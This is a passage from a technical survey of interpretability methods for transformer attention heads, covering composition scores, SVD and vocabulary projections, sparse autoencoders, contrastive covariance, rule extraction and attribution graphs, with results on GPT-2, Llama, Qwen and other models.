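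Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, first tried the composition score on these heads. Heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random ones. Merullo and colleagues therefore split each head's matrices with a singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{r=1}^{64} \sigma_r\, a_r b_r^\top .$$

Each piece reads one direction $b_r$ and writes one direction $a_r$, with strength $\sigma_r$. In the invented pair of heads that share one direction, the shared piece alone scores 0.125 against the whole later head, more than three times chance.

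The real heads behaved similarly. When paired with mover head 9.9, one piece of inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) scored five standard deviations above the average for 8.6's pieces. Two pieces of duplicate-token head 3.0 were similar outliers for V-composition with inhibition heads. The method found no such outlier for K-composition between a previous-token head and an induction head, so it doesn't uncover every connection.

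Merullo and colleagues then deleted individual pieces from the weights and measured how much more attention the mover head gave to the correct name than to the first mention of the repeated one. Deleting the highest-scoring piece of an inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14%, though head 7.3 showed little effect. In a stricter test that kept only one piece of each inhibition head, the difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the pieces with the highest composition scores, and to 0.04 when they kept those with the largest singular values. A head's strongest direction may therefore not be the one that matters to a particular later head.

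The signal encoded a name's position. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of inhibition head 8.10 with a multiple of one fixed direction. Depending on the multiple's sign, the mover head avoided either the first name or the second, whatever the names were. Transplanting the signals between nearly identical sentences removed an average of 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name, but reversed the prediction in only 35% of cases.

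The inhibition heads are also active in ordinary lists, where they attend from commas to earlier items. To test longer lists, Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small prompts that listed several objects, then repeated all but one, and had the model supply the missing object. They could direct the mover head to specific list positions by varying three of the inhibition pieces together, but this broke down at around nine or ten objects. With three objects, setting the pieces for the missing object's position raised accuracy from 64% to 86%. Because the intervention supplied that position, the gain shows that the mover head responds to the signal, not that the model could have computed the position itself.

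### Measuring every pair of heads

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, use composition to map a whole model before choosing a task. They borrow their statistics from brain imaging but do not claim that transformers work like brains. For every pair of heads in different layers, they add up the Frobenius norms of the three matrix products. They also record the length of the vector each head writes at every token of a text, and correlate these lengths between heads after removing the part explained by the length of the residual stream vector.

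Computing the norms is cheap because the products never have to be written out. For K-composition,

$$\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\left( M^\top \big(W_Q^{(2)} W_Q^{(2)\top}\big)\, M\, \big(W_V^{(1)} W_V^{(1)\top}\big) \right), \qquad M = W_K^{(2)} W_O^{(1)},$$

and every matrix inside the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is only $d_h \times d_h$. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 heads, this reduces memory use about a thousandfold.

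Li and colleagues checked whether the model's grouped-query attention, in which each group of four query heads shares key and value matrices, shows up in their maps. This sharing directly makes K- and V-composition similar within a group, so the correlations are more informative. Their average size was 0.360 for heads in the same group and 0.176 for heads in the same layer but different groups. When an algorithm sorted all heads into communities by these correlations, on average 79.5% of a group's heads ended up together, compared with 68.5% by chance.

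These results show that the activity measure detects a known feature of the design. They provide little evidence about composition, because heads in the same layer can't read one another's outputs. The norms also combine all of a head's directions, which made the composition score so noisy in GPT-2 Small. The formula leaves out RoPE, so for Q- and K-composition in Llama it describes only a query-key offset of zero. Li and colleagues present the maps as a source of hypotheses for causal experiments.

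### Tracing the cause of one attention weight

A different approach starts from one instance of a head attending to a token and works backwards. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that removing what those components wrote to that subspace would have stopped the head from attending to the token. The method, which they call attention-causal communication (ACC), builds on the finding that a head's attention to a given token usually depends on only a few singular directions of $W_{QK}$. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) had already used this finding to trace signals in GPT-2 Small.

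The softmax makes it hard to divide an attention weight among its causes. Franco and Crovella therefore replace it with relative attention, a token's score minus the average score of the others:

$$c_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{i-1} \sum_{j' \neq j} s_{ij'} .$$

Relative attention is linear in the scores, so it splits exactly into contributions from singular directions, and each of those splits into contributions from the components that wrote to that direction. In the toy example, Sally's relative attention is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Any token that gets more than an equal share of the attention has a positive relative attention, but a token with a positive value can still get very little attention. With scores of 10, 5, 0 and 0, the second token has a relative attention of 1.7 but an attention weight below 1%.

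*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents an improved version, ACC++, which works with the attention weight itself. It treats what each earlier component writes along each singular direction as a candidate signal. It estimates how much each candidate affects the attention weight, then removes candidates in order of importance until the weight falls below a threshold. Repeating this for the heads that produced the signals gives a circuit for one text from a single run of the model.

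The circuits are much smaller than those from ACC. The table shows their average size for sentences like the one about Mary and John. A component counts separately at each token position.

| Model | ACC: components | ACC: signals | ACC++: components | ACC++: signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 205 | 639 | 85 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 354 | 76 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 7,086 | 87 | 215 |

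To interpret the signals, the researchers had a language model describe each one from texts where it was strong. A language-model judge then used the description to try to tell such texts from random ones. It did better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. Beating chance is a low bar, since even a vague description can be enough. ACC++ also doesn't explain what caused an MLP layer to write a signal, so its circuits are incomplete wherever an MLP layer is important.

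### One task, several circuits

The ACC++ study shows that models use different circuits for different prompts in the indirect object task, rather than one fixed circuit. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fall into two clear groups according to which name comes first, while in Pythia-160M they group by the wording of the sentence.

The mover head 9.9 takes part in both of GPT-2 Small's groups but receives very different signals in each. When the correct name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same feature at the last word, and the mover head matches the two. When the correct name comes first, the mover head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. The label "inhibition" is therefore incomplete, because an inhibition head's signal can also direct attention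 towards the right name.

This agrees with the positional signal that Merullo and colleagues found, but it does not settle what counts as a position. Researchers who trained sparse autoencoders on attention outputs concluded that GPT-2 Small tracks whether a name comes before or after "and". Descriptions such as "second item in a parallel pair" fit that account and a count of names equally well.

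The same study traced the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese with mGPT, a multilingual model. The languages shared many components, but some of the signals between those components were specific to one language. Circuits differed more between less closely related languages (the correlation with genetic distance was 0.88), though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

### A circuit for learning from examples

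In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) studied it in Gemma-2 2B on five tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Earlier work had proposed that attention heads collect task information from the answers in the examples, but this step explained only part of the model's performance.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives a fuller account for one kind of task in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each prompt contains sentences followed by arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant events and "bar" after unpleasant ones, then a new sentence for the model to label. Gao and Gao measure the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other.

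The core of the circuit performs induction, but it matches classes of sentence instead of tokens. About twenty middle-layer heads copy each sentence's class to the label that follows it. About ninety heads in later layers then compare the new sentence's class with the classes stored at the labels, and copy the labels whose classes match. The keys of these later heads carry the class, and their values carry the label's identity.

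Gao and Gao separated the two by transplanting keys and values between prompts. When they swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, the values at the label tokens in nine of Qwen's later layers accounted for 86% of the effect. When they replaced one example's sentence with a sentence from the other class, the margin fell by 2.87, and the keys at the label tokens in those layers accounted for 2.35 of that drop. A different sentence from the same class changed the margin by only 0.08, so the class is the stored information that matters.

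The readers also depend on Q-composition. In Qwen, two heads write the new sentence's class at the final position, and their outputs account for 40% of the effect of changing that class. The direction they write is almost perpendicular to the one that marks class at the labels (cosine 0.07), so this is another case in which a head matches two features that don't resemble each other.

A second signal in the query controls whether the readers retrieve anything. Qwen gives the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class and 96% with six. Early duplicate-token heads detect that a label has occurred before, and other heads pass this information to the final position. There it lowers the readers' scores for the attention sink, relative to those for matching labels, by 1.75 to 3.65 in the three readers Gao and Gao examined. When no label repeats, the readers attend mostly to the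 sink. Ablating sixteen duplicate-token heads moves the signal only about halfway to its value without repeats, and Gao and Gao don't know where the other half comes from. This gating signal is weaker in Llama, which still produces a label 67% of the time with four examples and no repeated labels, compared with 10% for Qwen.

Another two dozen heads in Qwen lower the logit of the most recent label. Ablating them together raises the margin by 1.39, nearly tripling it, but leaves the model biased towards whichever label came last.

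The usual way of drawing circuits, as connections between individual heads, works poorly here. No head that writes the class to the labels accounts for more than 5% of the effect, and ablating six of the most important ones has no more effect than ablating six random heads. Ablating twenty readers together lowers Qwen's margin by 0.74, while ablating any single reader lowers it by at most 0.09. Gao and Gao attribute this to the limited size of each head's write. No head directly contributes more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. They therefore predicted that ablating the seven heads with the largest direct contributions in the last layers would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5, but it fell by 0.16, with a confidence interval that included zero.

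## Methods for finding the features a head uses

The toy head's features were already labelled, but in a real model researchers have to find the features first. They can't use the arithmetic to check whether they found the right ones. The methods differ mainly in what they take as given. Some use only the weights, some learn features from the model's activations, and one starts from a feature the researcher already has in mind.

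### Singular vectors of the weights

The least compute-intensive method requires no text. It takes the read and write directions from an SVD of $W_{OV}$, or the query-side and key-side directions from an SVD of $W_{QK}$. To interpret a direction, one can treat it as a final residual stream vector, multiply it by the unembedding matrix and list the tokens with the highest scores.

Millidge and Black applied this method to GPT-2 models in 2022. One late head in GPT-2 Medium had $W_{OV}$ directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media, while random matrices produced no such themes. The first direction of a head often corresponded only to very common words. The method worked much less well for $W_{QK}$.

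More recent work builds on the same idea. *Beyond Components* (2025) uses singular directions to separate independent computations inside single heads and MLP layers. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) applies the SVD to MLP weights and presents it as an alternative to SAEs and transcoders, which only approximate the model. An SVD reproduces a matrix exactly, but so do infinitely many other decompositions.

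The toy head shows how the SVD can go wrong. Suppose both of its pair weights are 1, and the key features "previous token was Aunt" and "is a name" overlap, with a cosine of 0.6. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the two query features, which are perpendicular, and $u'_1$ and $u'_2$ their counterparts on the key side, all of length one. With the scaling absorbed, $W_{QK}$ is the left-hand side of

$$u_1 u_1'^\top + u_2 u_2'^\top = \tfrac12 (u_1+u_2)(u'_1+u'_2)^\top + \tfrac12 (u_1-u_2)(u'_1-u'_2)^\top .$$

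The right-hand side of the equation is the SVD of the left-hand side, with singular values of 1.26 and 0.63. The head makes two separate matches, but the SVD returns their sum and difference, because singular vectors on the same side must be perpendicular and the two key features are not. If the key features were perpendicular too, the singular values would be equal and both sides would be valid SVDs. A tiny change in the weights could then determine which one a computer returns.

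Superposition makes this worse because a head with 128 dimensions has at most 128 singular pairs. If it responds to 1,000 features, most pairs have to combine several of them. The SVD also depends only on the weights, so a singular value measures how much the head amplifies a direction even if no text ever activates that direction. This fits Merullo and colleagues' finding in GPT-2 Small that keeping the inhibition heads' strongest directions preserved almost none of their effect on the mover head. Learning the rank-one pieces from data avoids some of these problems, since the pieces then don't have to be perpendicular.

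### Reading the matrices through the vocabulary

Another option is to use the model's tokens as the features. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, describe each residual stream vector by its dot products with all the token embeddings, $t_i = W_E^\top x_i$. If $R$ is a matrix that undoes this step, so that $x_i = R\,t_i$, then

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = t_i^\top \left(R^\top W_{QK} R\right) t_j .$$

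The matrix in brackets has an entry for every pair of tokens, about 2.5 billion in GPT-2, so people can read only the largest entries. Dar and colleagues found that with an exact inverse, the top tokens in a list represent the underlying vector poorly. They therefore use $W_E$ in place of $R$. The resulting table, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$, is easier to read but no longer reproduces the score exactly. For the output side, the table is $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, which was also used to identify copying and successor heads.

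Dar and colleagues picked a few of GPT-2 Medium's 384 heads by hand and listed the 50 largest pairs for each. Some heads paired parts of a word, and others had pairs related to gender or geography. A hand-picked sample can't show how common such heads are. They have stronger evidence from two copies of BERT, an older language model, trained from different random starting points. The copies share a vocabulary but not their internal coordinates. When Dar and colleagues projected each copy's weights through its own embeddings, the weights of a layer in one copy correlated best with those of the same layer in the other. Without the projection, the matching looked random. So the projection recovers something both models learned, although this doesn't show that the largest pairs describe what a head does on real text.

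Dar and colleagues also project single rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$. These readings need more caution than the table of pairs, because a change of coordinates inside the head changes the rows but not the attention scores.

### Testing heads for known relations

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned the output-side table into a systematic test called MAPS. The researcher supplies a list of token pairs that express a relation, such as "France" and "Paris". A head's score is the fraction of pairs for which the second token is among the $k$ tokens that the head promotes most when it attends to the first. In most models, $k$ is 10, or 1 for copying. A head counts as implementing the relation if it scores at least 15%. Elhelo and Geva scored every head of six models on 20 relations.

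The first check compared the scores with the heads' actual outputs on prompts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the correlations were above 0.7, but some relations had lower ones. For mapping a word to its last letter, the correlation was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when it could attend normally. The scores also matched the outputs fairly well for names that the tokenizer splits into several tokens.

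They then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero, up to 150 in most models, and asked the model questions that require the relation. The table gives accuracies for Pythia 12B in percent. The last two columns are for questions about other relations.

| Relation | No heads removed | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Other relations: none removed | Other relations: same heads removed |
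|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97 | 0 | 95 | 89 | 90 |
| Year to following year | 92 | 0 | 87 | 83 | 79 |
| Copying | 100 | 68 | 100 | 95 | 88 |
| Word to first letter | 91 | 34 | 87 | 91 | 74 |
| Adjective to comparative | 91 | 20 | 82 | 92 | 63 |

The result for capitals is striking because the heads were identified from the weights alone, and removing them barely affected other abilities. The heads for comparatives are clearly less specific. In the Llama 3.1 models, the drops from removing heads were often smaller, but for 9 of 11 relations they still exceeded the drops in both the random and the other-relation comparisons.

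Elhelo and Geva also used MAPS to find 25 heads in GPT-2 Small that resemble the name-copying and name-suppressing heads of the indirect object circuit but are missing from the circuit's published description. They suggest that these heads may serve related tasks. The weights that MAPS examines show what a head would write if it attended to a name. Whether the head ever attends to one depends on $W_{QK}$, which MAPS leaves out.

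To find relations outside a predefined list, Elhelo and Geva take the 30 tokens whose embeddings $W_{OV}$ lengthens most. For each one, they list the five tokens that the head promotes most, then ask GPT-4o, a language model, to describe any pattern. It described one for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One head maps "day" to "month" and "month" to "year", and another completes "inhib" to "inhibition". In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern.

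In GPT-2 XL, the token pairs selected this way overlapped by only 1% on average with the largest entries in the table, which Dar and colleagues had examined. Two sensible ways of ranking the same matrix can therefore give almost entirely different lists for a head.

Both projects can describe only relations between pairs of tokens, which excludes idioms and position. Coverage is also poor in early layers, where GPT-4o found patterns in only 20 to 60% of heads. Elhelo and Geva think that early layers may compute general-purpose features that don't correspond to output tokens but are used by later layers.

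### Dictionaries of what attention layers write

An SAE can find features that have no token of their own. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the results $r_i^{(h)}$ of all the heads in a layer, joined into one long vector before $W_O$ acts on them. They joined the results so that the SAE could find features that several heads write together.

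Before its threshold, the activation of an SAE feature is a dot product with this long vector, so it splits into a sum over heads. With the attention pattern fixed, each head's part splits further into a sum over attended tokens:

$$\sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^{(h)}_{ij}\; e_h^\top W_V^{(h)} x_j ,$$

where $e_h$ is the part of the feature's reading direction that belongs to head $h$, and bias terms are left out. The method thus shows which head and which token activated a feature in a given text. Kissane and colleagues also estimate from the weights alone how much of a feature each head writes, by comparing the lengths of the heads' parts of its writing direction. This second measure is less secure, because those lengths depend on the choice of coordinates for the values.

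Across the twelve layers of GPT-2 Small, the SAEs had between 3 and 21 active features on average. When Kissane and colleagues replaced a layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction, they recovered between 76 and 99% of the increase in loss caused by setting that output to zero. They judged 80% of a random sample of features interpretable. They found induction features in several models, including one in a small two-layer model for "board is next because it followed this token before". Other features tracked context, such as whether the current sentence is a question or the text is about pets. In a million tokens, the "board" feature was inactive in 68 cases that fit its description, and "board" was a poor prediction in all of them.

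Kissane and colleagues also used the SAEs to study how GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about Mary and John. Earlier work had shown that the circuit passes on a signal about name position, but not what the signal contained. Kissane's team removed a single layer's features one at a time at the repeated name. Removing any of three features had a large effect, and all three depended on whether the name's first mention came before or after "and".

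This suggested an experiment that doesn't rely on the SAEs. The researchers replaced the outputs of two attention layers at the repeated name with outputs from prompts that had other names and filler text that changed all the distances, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept about 93% of its preference for the correct name, relative to setting the outputs to zero. When the replacement outputs came from prompts that only changed "and" to "alongside", it kept about 43%. The signal therefore depends heavily on the word "and", and a simple count of names can't explain it. The 43% suggests that "and" isn't the only cue.

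To examine how the signal directs attention, they also passed the features through an inhibition head's $W_{OV}$ and then the mover head's $W_{QK}$, and tabulated the result against features from a residual-stream SAE on the key side. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variation in this part of the attention score over 100 prompts, and entries involving an SAE's error explained about 15%. But the SAEs for some layers removed information that the task needs, so they couldn't follow the whole circuit this way.

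### A dictionary for queries and keys

Such a table covers the features active in particular prompts. One can also compute the pair weights $P_{ab}$ for an entire residual-stream SAE, but the result is hard to use. With 16,000 features, the table for one head has over 250 million entries. In an informal attempt on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, one feature for numbered lists appeared in nearly half of one head's largest entries, paired with features such as those for scripts, surfaces and the Hall of Fame.

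Large entries can also be misleading. As Wynroe and Sharkey point out, the table assumes every feature has the same strength, and a model may give two features similar directions because they never occur together and so can't interfere. Another problem is that an ordinary SAE is trained to reconstruct everything in the residual stream, including much that has no influence on attention in the layer.

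A bilinear dictionary learns features from the attention pattern. One network produces the queries for all the heads in a layer and another produces the keys, each using a few active features. Training penalises both errors in the resulting attention pattern and the number of active features. A second stage trains a mask to delete the entries in the table of feature pairs that aren't needed to reproduce the pattern.

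Each network started with 2,400 features for a layer of GPT-2 Small and used about 14 to 20 at a time. Most of the features stopped activating altogether during training.

| Layer (from zero) | Query features left | Key features left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 |

Most of the pair weights that the mask deleted belonged to features that were never active. Wynroe and Sharkey estimate that the mask deleted 80 to 90% of the pairs among features still in use. The other features may have been inactive because attention in these layers needs surprisingly few features, or because the training was poor. They think both explanations are possible, since they did not use the standard remedy for inactive features.

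The dictionary did recover known behaviour. In layer 10, the most active pair for a mover head and for the suppression head had a key feature for names. Several query features matched it, including one that activates on titles before a name, and the head responded to them with different strengths. This could help explain why GPT-2 Small has so many heads that copy names, if each specialises in different contexts.

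Another query feature was active on a large share of tokens and looked meaningless by itself. In the table, one of its strongest matches was a key feature for the beginning marker, so it apparently makes several heads attend more to the sink. Many other features and pairs remained hard to interpret, and the dictionary doesn't cover what the heads write. The table's size could also become a problem, because training the mask requires the full table. For a layer with 32 heads, 16,000 query features and 16,000 key features, it would have over 8 billion entries.

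### Contrastive covariance

Lee and colleagues instead start with a feature they want to find. They compare keys that match the query on this feature with keys that don't, keeping everything else the same on average.

Their artificial task, in which a head has to find an item by two random codes, makes it possible to derive what this comparison isolates. Suppose the query carries the codes $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a key carries $y_1$ and $y_2$, so that

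$$q = Q_1 z_1 + Q_2 z_2, \qquad k = K_1 y_1 + K_2 y_2 .$$

Here $Q_1$ combines $W_Q$ with the matrix that embeds the first code in the query token, and the other three matrices are similar. Noise and the item's label are left out. Averaging $q k^\top$ over many samples gives

$$\mathbb{E}[q k^\top] = Q_1 \mathbb{E}[z_1 y_1^\top] K_1^\top + Q_1 \mathbb{E}[z_1 y_2^\top] K_2^\top + Q_2 \mathbb{E}[z_2 y_1^\top] K_1^\top + Q_2 \mathbb{E}[z_2 y_2^\top] K_2^\top .$$

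Call this average $C^+$ when the keys match the query's first code ($y_1 = z_1$), and $C^-$ when they don't. The second code of the key, $y_2$, is the same random draw in both cases. The two middle terms are zero because the codes are independent and average to zero. The last term is the same in $C^+$ and $C^-$, so it drops out of the difference:

$$\Delta C = C^+ - C^- = Q_1 \left( \mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1^\top] - \mathbb{E}[z_1 y_1^\top]_{\,y_1 \neq z_1} \right) K_1^\top .$$

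For codes made of random ±1 entries, the bracket is a multiple of the identity, so $\Delta C$ is a multiple of $Q_1 K_1^\top$, which contains only the first code. An SVD of $\Delta C$ then gives the space the code occupies in the queries (the left singular vectors) and in the keys (the right singular vectors). The number of singular values needed to reach 99% of the squared Frobenius norm is an estimate of the code's rank.

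This use of the SVD avoids most of the earlier objections. $\Delta C$ depends partly on the inputs, and only the space spanned by the singular vectors matters, so individual vectors can be mixtures without causing a problem. The 99% rule still depends somewhat on the head's coordinates, because changing them turns $\Delta C$ into $M \Delta C M^{-1}$, which has the same exact rank but different singular values.

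Lee and colleagues trained heads with 8 and 16 dimensions on codes of various lengths. When the two codes together needed fewer dimensions than the head had, the method recovered both ranks correctly. When they needed more, the codes overlapped and the estimated ranks were wrong.

To test the recovered spaces, they swapped parts of the keys. If the columns of $V$ are a code's key-side directions, the correct item's key $k$ and another item's key $k'$ become

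$$k + V V^\top (k' - k) \qquad \text{and} \qquad k' + V V^\top (k - k') .$$

Swapping both codes moved all of the attention to the other item. Swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less of it, except when the codes took up nearly all of the head's dimensions, because a random subspace of that size contains almost the entire key.

### Categories and bindings in Llama

Lee and colleagues first studied filter heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Given a list of items followed by a category such as fruits, these heads attend to the items in that category. The team computed $\Delta C$ separately for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, and each result had rank one, giving one direction per category. They then took two items from different categories and swapped the parts of their keys that lie in the space spanned by the five directions. This shifted much of the attention to the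 wrong item, far more than the same swap in a random five-dimensional space. Some attention stayed on the correct item, so these heads must also use other features.

The toy head suggests a reason not to read too much into the rank of one. In its two-dimensional version, the query at "Aunt" is $(2,1)$, and the keys for "Sally" and "Tom" are $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$. With "Sally" as the match and "Tom" as the mismatch,

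$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The key direction, $(1,0)$, correctly represents "previous token was Aunt". But the query direction is the whole query, including the part for "a name is expected", and the rank is one because there was only one query. Something similar could happen with prompts that all ask for fruits. If the queries and keys vary independently within a category, $\Delta C$ is the average query times the difference between two average keys, so its rank is one regardless of how the head represents fruits. The swaps don't have this weakness, since they change only the keys.

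The second case is binding, or how a model keeps track of what belongs together. Each prompt places nine objects in labelled boxes and asks which box holds one of them. Earlier work had proposed that models use both the object's position in the list and its identity. Lee and colleagues isolated position by always asking about the same object but shuffling the order, then comparing the box at the object's position with the other boxes. They isolated identity by pairing each prompt with a copy that asks about a different object, then comparing the two objects' boxes.

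The study covered nine heads that attend to the correct box at least 30% of the time. The order signal usually had a rank of 2 or 3 and the identity signal a rank of 9 or 10. Neither rank kept growing with more objects, so the model doesn't appear to use a separate dimension for every object. Swapping either signal between the correct box and another one moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same ranks had a negligible effect.

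Dividing the attention scores between the two signals also reveals errors that are hard to see in the attention pattern. In one example, the order signal wrongly favoured one box and the identity signal favoured another, but both effects were barely visible in the head's final attention. Each score also had a third component that belonged to neither signal.

The main limitation is that someone has to think of the feature and write prompts that vary it independently of everything else. Even then, the model may not treat that feature as a single unit. When the artificial head had enough capacity, it treated each component of a code separately, although the researchers had defined the code as one feature.

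### Rules for attention features

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on the output of each head in GPT-2 Small and tried to describe what activates each SAE feature, using rules about features in the head's input. A rule uses two numbers that depend only on weights and feature directions. One is the pair weight between a query feature and a key feature. The other, which they call the value score, measures how strongly the key feature activates the output feature once the head attends to it.

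If both numbers are high, the result is a skip-gram rule. For example, one first-layer feature activates on "then" when "If" came earlier, and a single pair of features accounts for most of its behaviour.

An absence rule arises when another key feature has a higher pair weight but a low or negative value score. For example, one output feature activates on "com" when "://" came earlier, as it does near the end of a web address. The key feature for "://" has a pair weight of 0.079 and a value score of 0.119, while the one for "twitter" has a pair weight of 0.097 and a value score of −0.007. If "twitter" is in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and contributes almost nothing, so the output feature stays inactive. Texts that strongly activate the feature would not reveal this rule, because "twitter" is missing from them.

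A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. For example, one first-layer feature is more active when "games" appears several times, which the softmax makes possible. Suppose each "games" has a score of 2, the attention sink has a score of 4, and there are no other tokens. One occurrence gets 12% of the attention and three together get 29%, so a feature with a threshold between these values activates only when "games" is repeated.

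To find rules, Friedman and colleagues take the 100 key features with the highest value scores and the 100 best query features for each. They rank these 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by how strongly the output feature responds to small changes in the pair's weight on sample texts. With the second ranking, fewer rules captured more of a feature's activations, but they also produced more false positives.

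About 100 skip-gram rules described a majority of features well, with worse results in later layers. The test was fairly easy because the rules only had to distinguish the texts that activate a feature most strongly from random texts where it is inactive. Random texts are seldom similar enough to the active ones to expose a rule that is too broad. Absence rules were found for more than a quarter of features even in the first layer. Adding copies of the distracting token to first-layer examples lowered the features' activations, as the rules predict.

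Friedman and colleagues point out that the search assumes the key feature that attracts attention also activates the output feature. This assumption fails for a feature that activates when the previous token is an adjective, because position would determine the attention and meaning would determine the output. It also fails in the toy head, where "previous token was Aunt" and "is a name" attract attention to "Sally", but "current token is Sally" activates "say Sally". A search by value score would select "current token is Sally", which has no effect on attention, and miss the rule. Induction heads also use different features for attention and output, so the problem affects one of the most common things heads do.

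### What each method takes for granted

| Method | What it assumes | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| SVD of the weights | Features are perpendicular, and the strongest directions matter most | Which directions real text activates |
| Vocabulary projection | Features correspond to tokens | Position, phrases and much of the early layers |
| SAE on attention outputs | Each output is a sum of a few learned features | Why the head attended where it did |
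| Bilinear dictionary | A few feature pairs determine the attention pattern | What the head writes |
| Contrastive covariance | The researcher knows the feature and can vary it independently | The part of the score outside the chosen features |
| Rule extraction | The same key feature attracts attention and activates the output | Behaviour that depends on several features at one token |

The methods that use only weights apply to every possible text but don't show which of their findings the model uses. The learned dictionaries are fitted to real text, but they leave an error term and contain features that nobody can label. Contrastive covariance is the easiest to test, because it gives a specific prediction of what a swap will do, but it can't be used to discover a feature that no one has thought of. The work on "and" in GPT-2 Small suggests a way to combine these strengths. The SAEs pointed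 to a feature that researchers had missed, and an experiment that didn't involve the SAEs then confirmed most of the SAE result.

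## Tracing why a model attended to a token

QK attribution explains one head's score for one pair of positions. To explain a large model's answer, researchers also have to find which of the model's hundreds or thousands of heads to examine. They can do this with an attribution graph, which maps which features influenced which others on a single prompt and ends at the tokens the model was likely to output.

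### Graphs with frozen attention

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built attribution graphs from a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For a given prompt, they replaced the model's MLPs with these reconstructions and added back the errors, so the result matched the original model exactly on that prompt. They also froze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on the prompt.

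With these values fixed, each feature's direct effect on a later one is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$E_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $f_s$ is the source's activation. The number $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every route from the directions that $s$ writes to the direction that $t$ reads, through the residual stream and the heads' $W_{OV}$ matrices. The edges into a feature sum to its activation before the threshold. The graph also has nodes for input tokens, output tokens and errors. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour explained.

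In one example, a small 18-layer language model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter in the right place, and then to a "say DAG" feature. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend, which a graph with frozen attention leaves out.

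The toy head shows how large this omission can be. Deleting "previous token was Aunt" at "Sally" lowers the head's attention to "Sally" from 0.84 to 0.42, which halves the head's contribution to "say Sally". With the attention weight frozen at 0.84, the same deletion leaves that contribution unchanged, so the graph has no edge between the two features.

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "B" when asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph for this prompt shows that information about "B" reached the output, but not why heads read it from there rather than from "A" or "C". Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

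In 2024, Ge and colleagues isolated a circuit with transcoders and then interpreted the attention scores of heads within it. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues made this a general procedure by finding which heads carry each edge of a graph and applying QK attribution to those heads.

### Too many paths

An edge between transcoder features may span many layers. At each attention layer in between, information can pass through any of the $H$ heads or skip them all by staying in the residual stream. Over $L$ attention layers, that makes

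$$(H+1)^L$$

possible paths. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 heads per layer, there are 13 paths across one attention layer, 169 across two and about 138 billion across ten. The count is higher still if one distinguishes the tokens that a path visits on the way. Computing the total effect is cheap because a single backward pass through the frozen model sums over all the paths. Dividing that total among the paths is the expensive part, and cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

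Kamath and colleagues avoid it by adding features at every layer as checkpoints, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. Several heads can still contribute to an edge, but chains of heads can't. They tried three ways of doing this:

- Replace each attention layer with a multi-token transcoder, whose features move information using weighted combinations of the layer's heads.
- Train SAEs on the attention layers' outputs and add their features to the transcoder graph.
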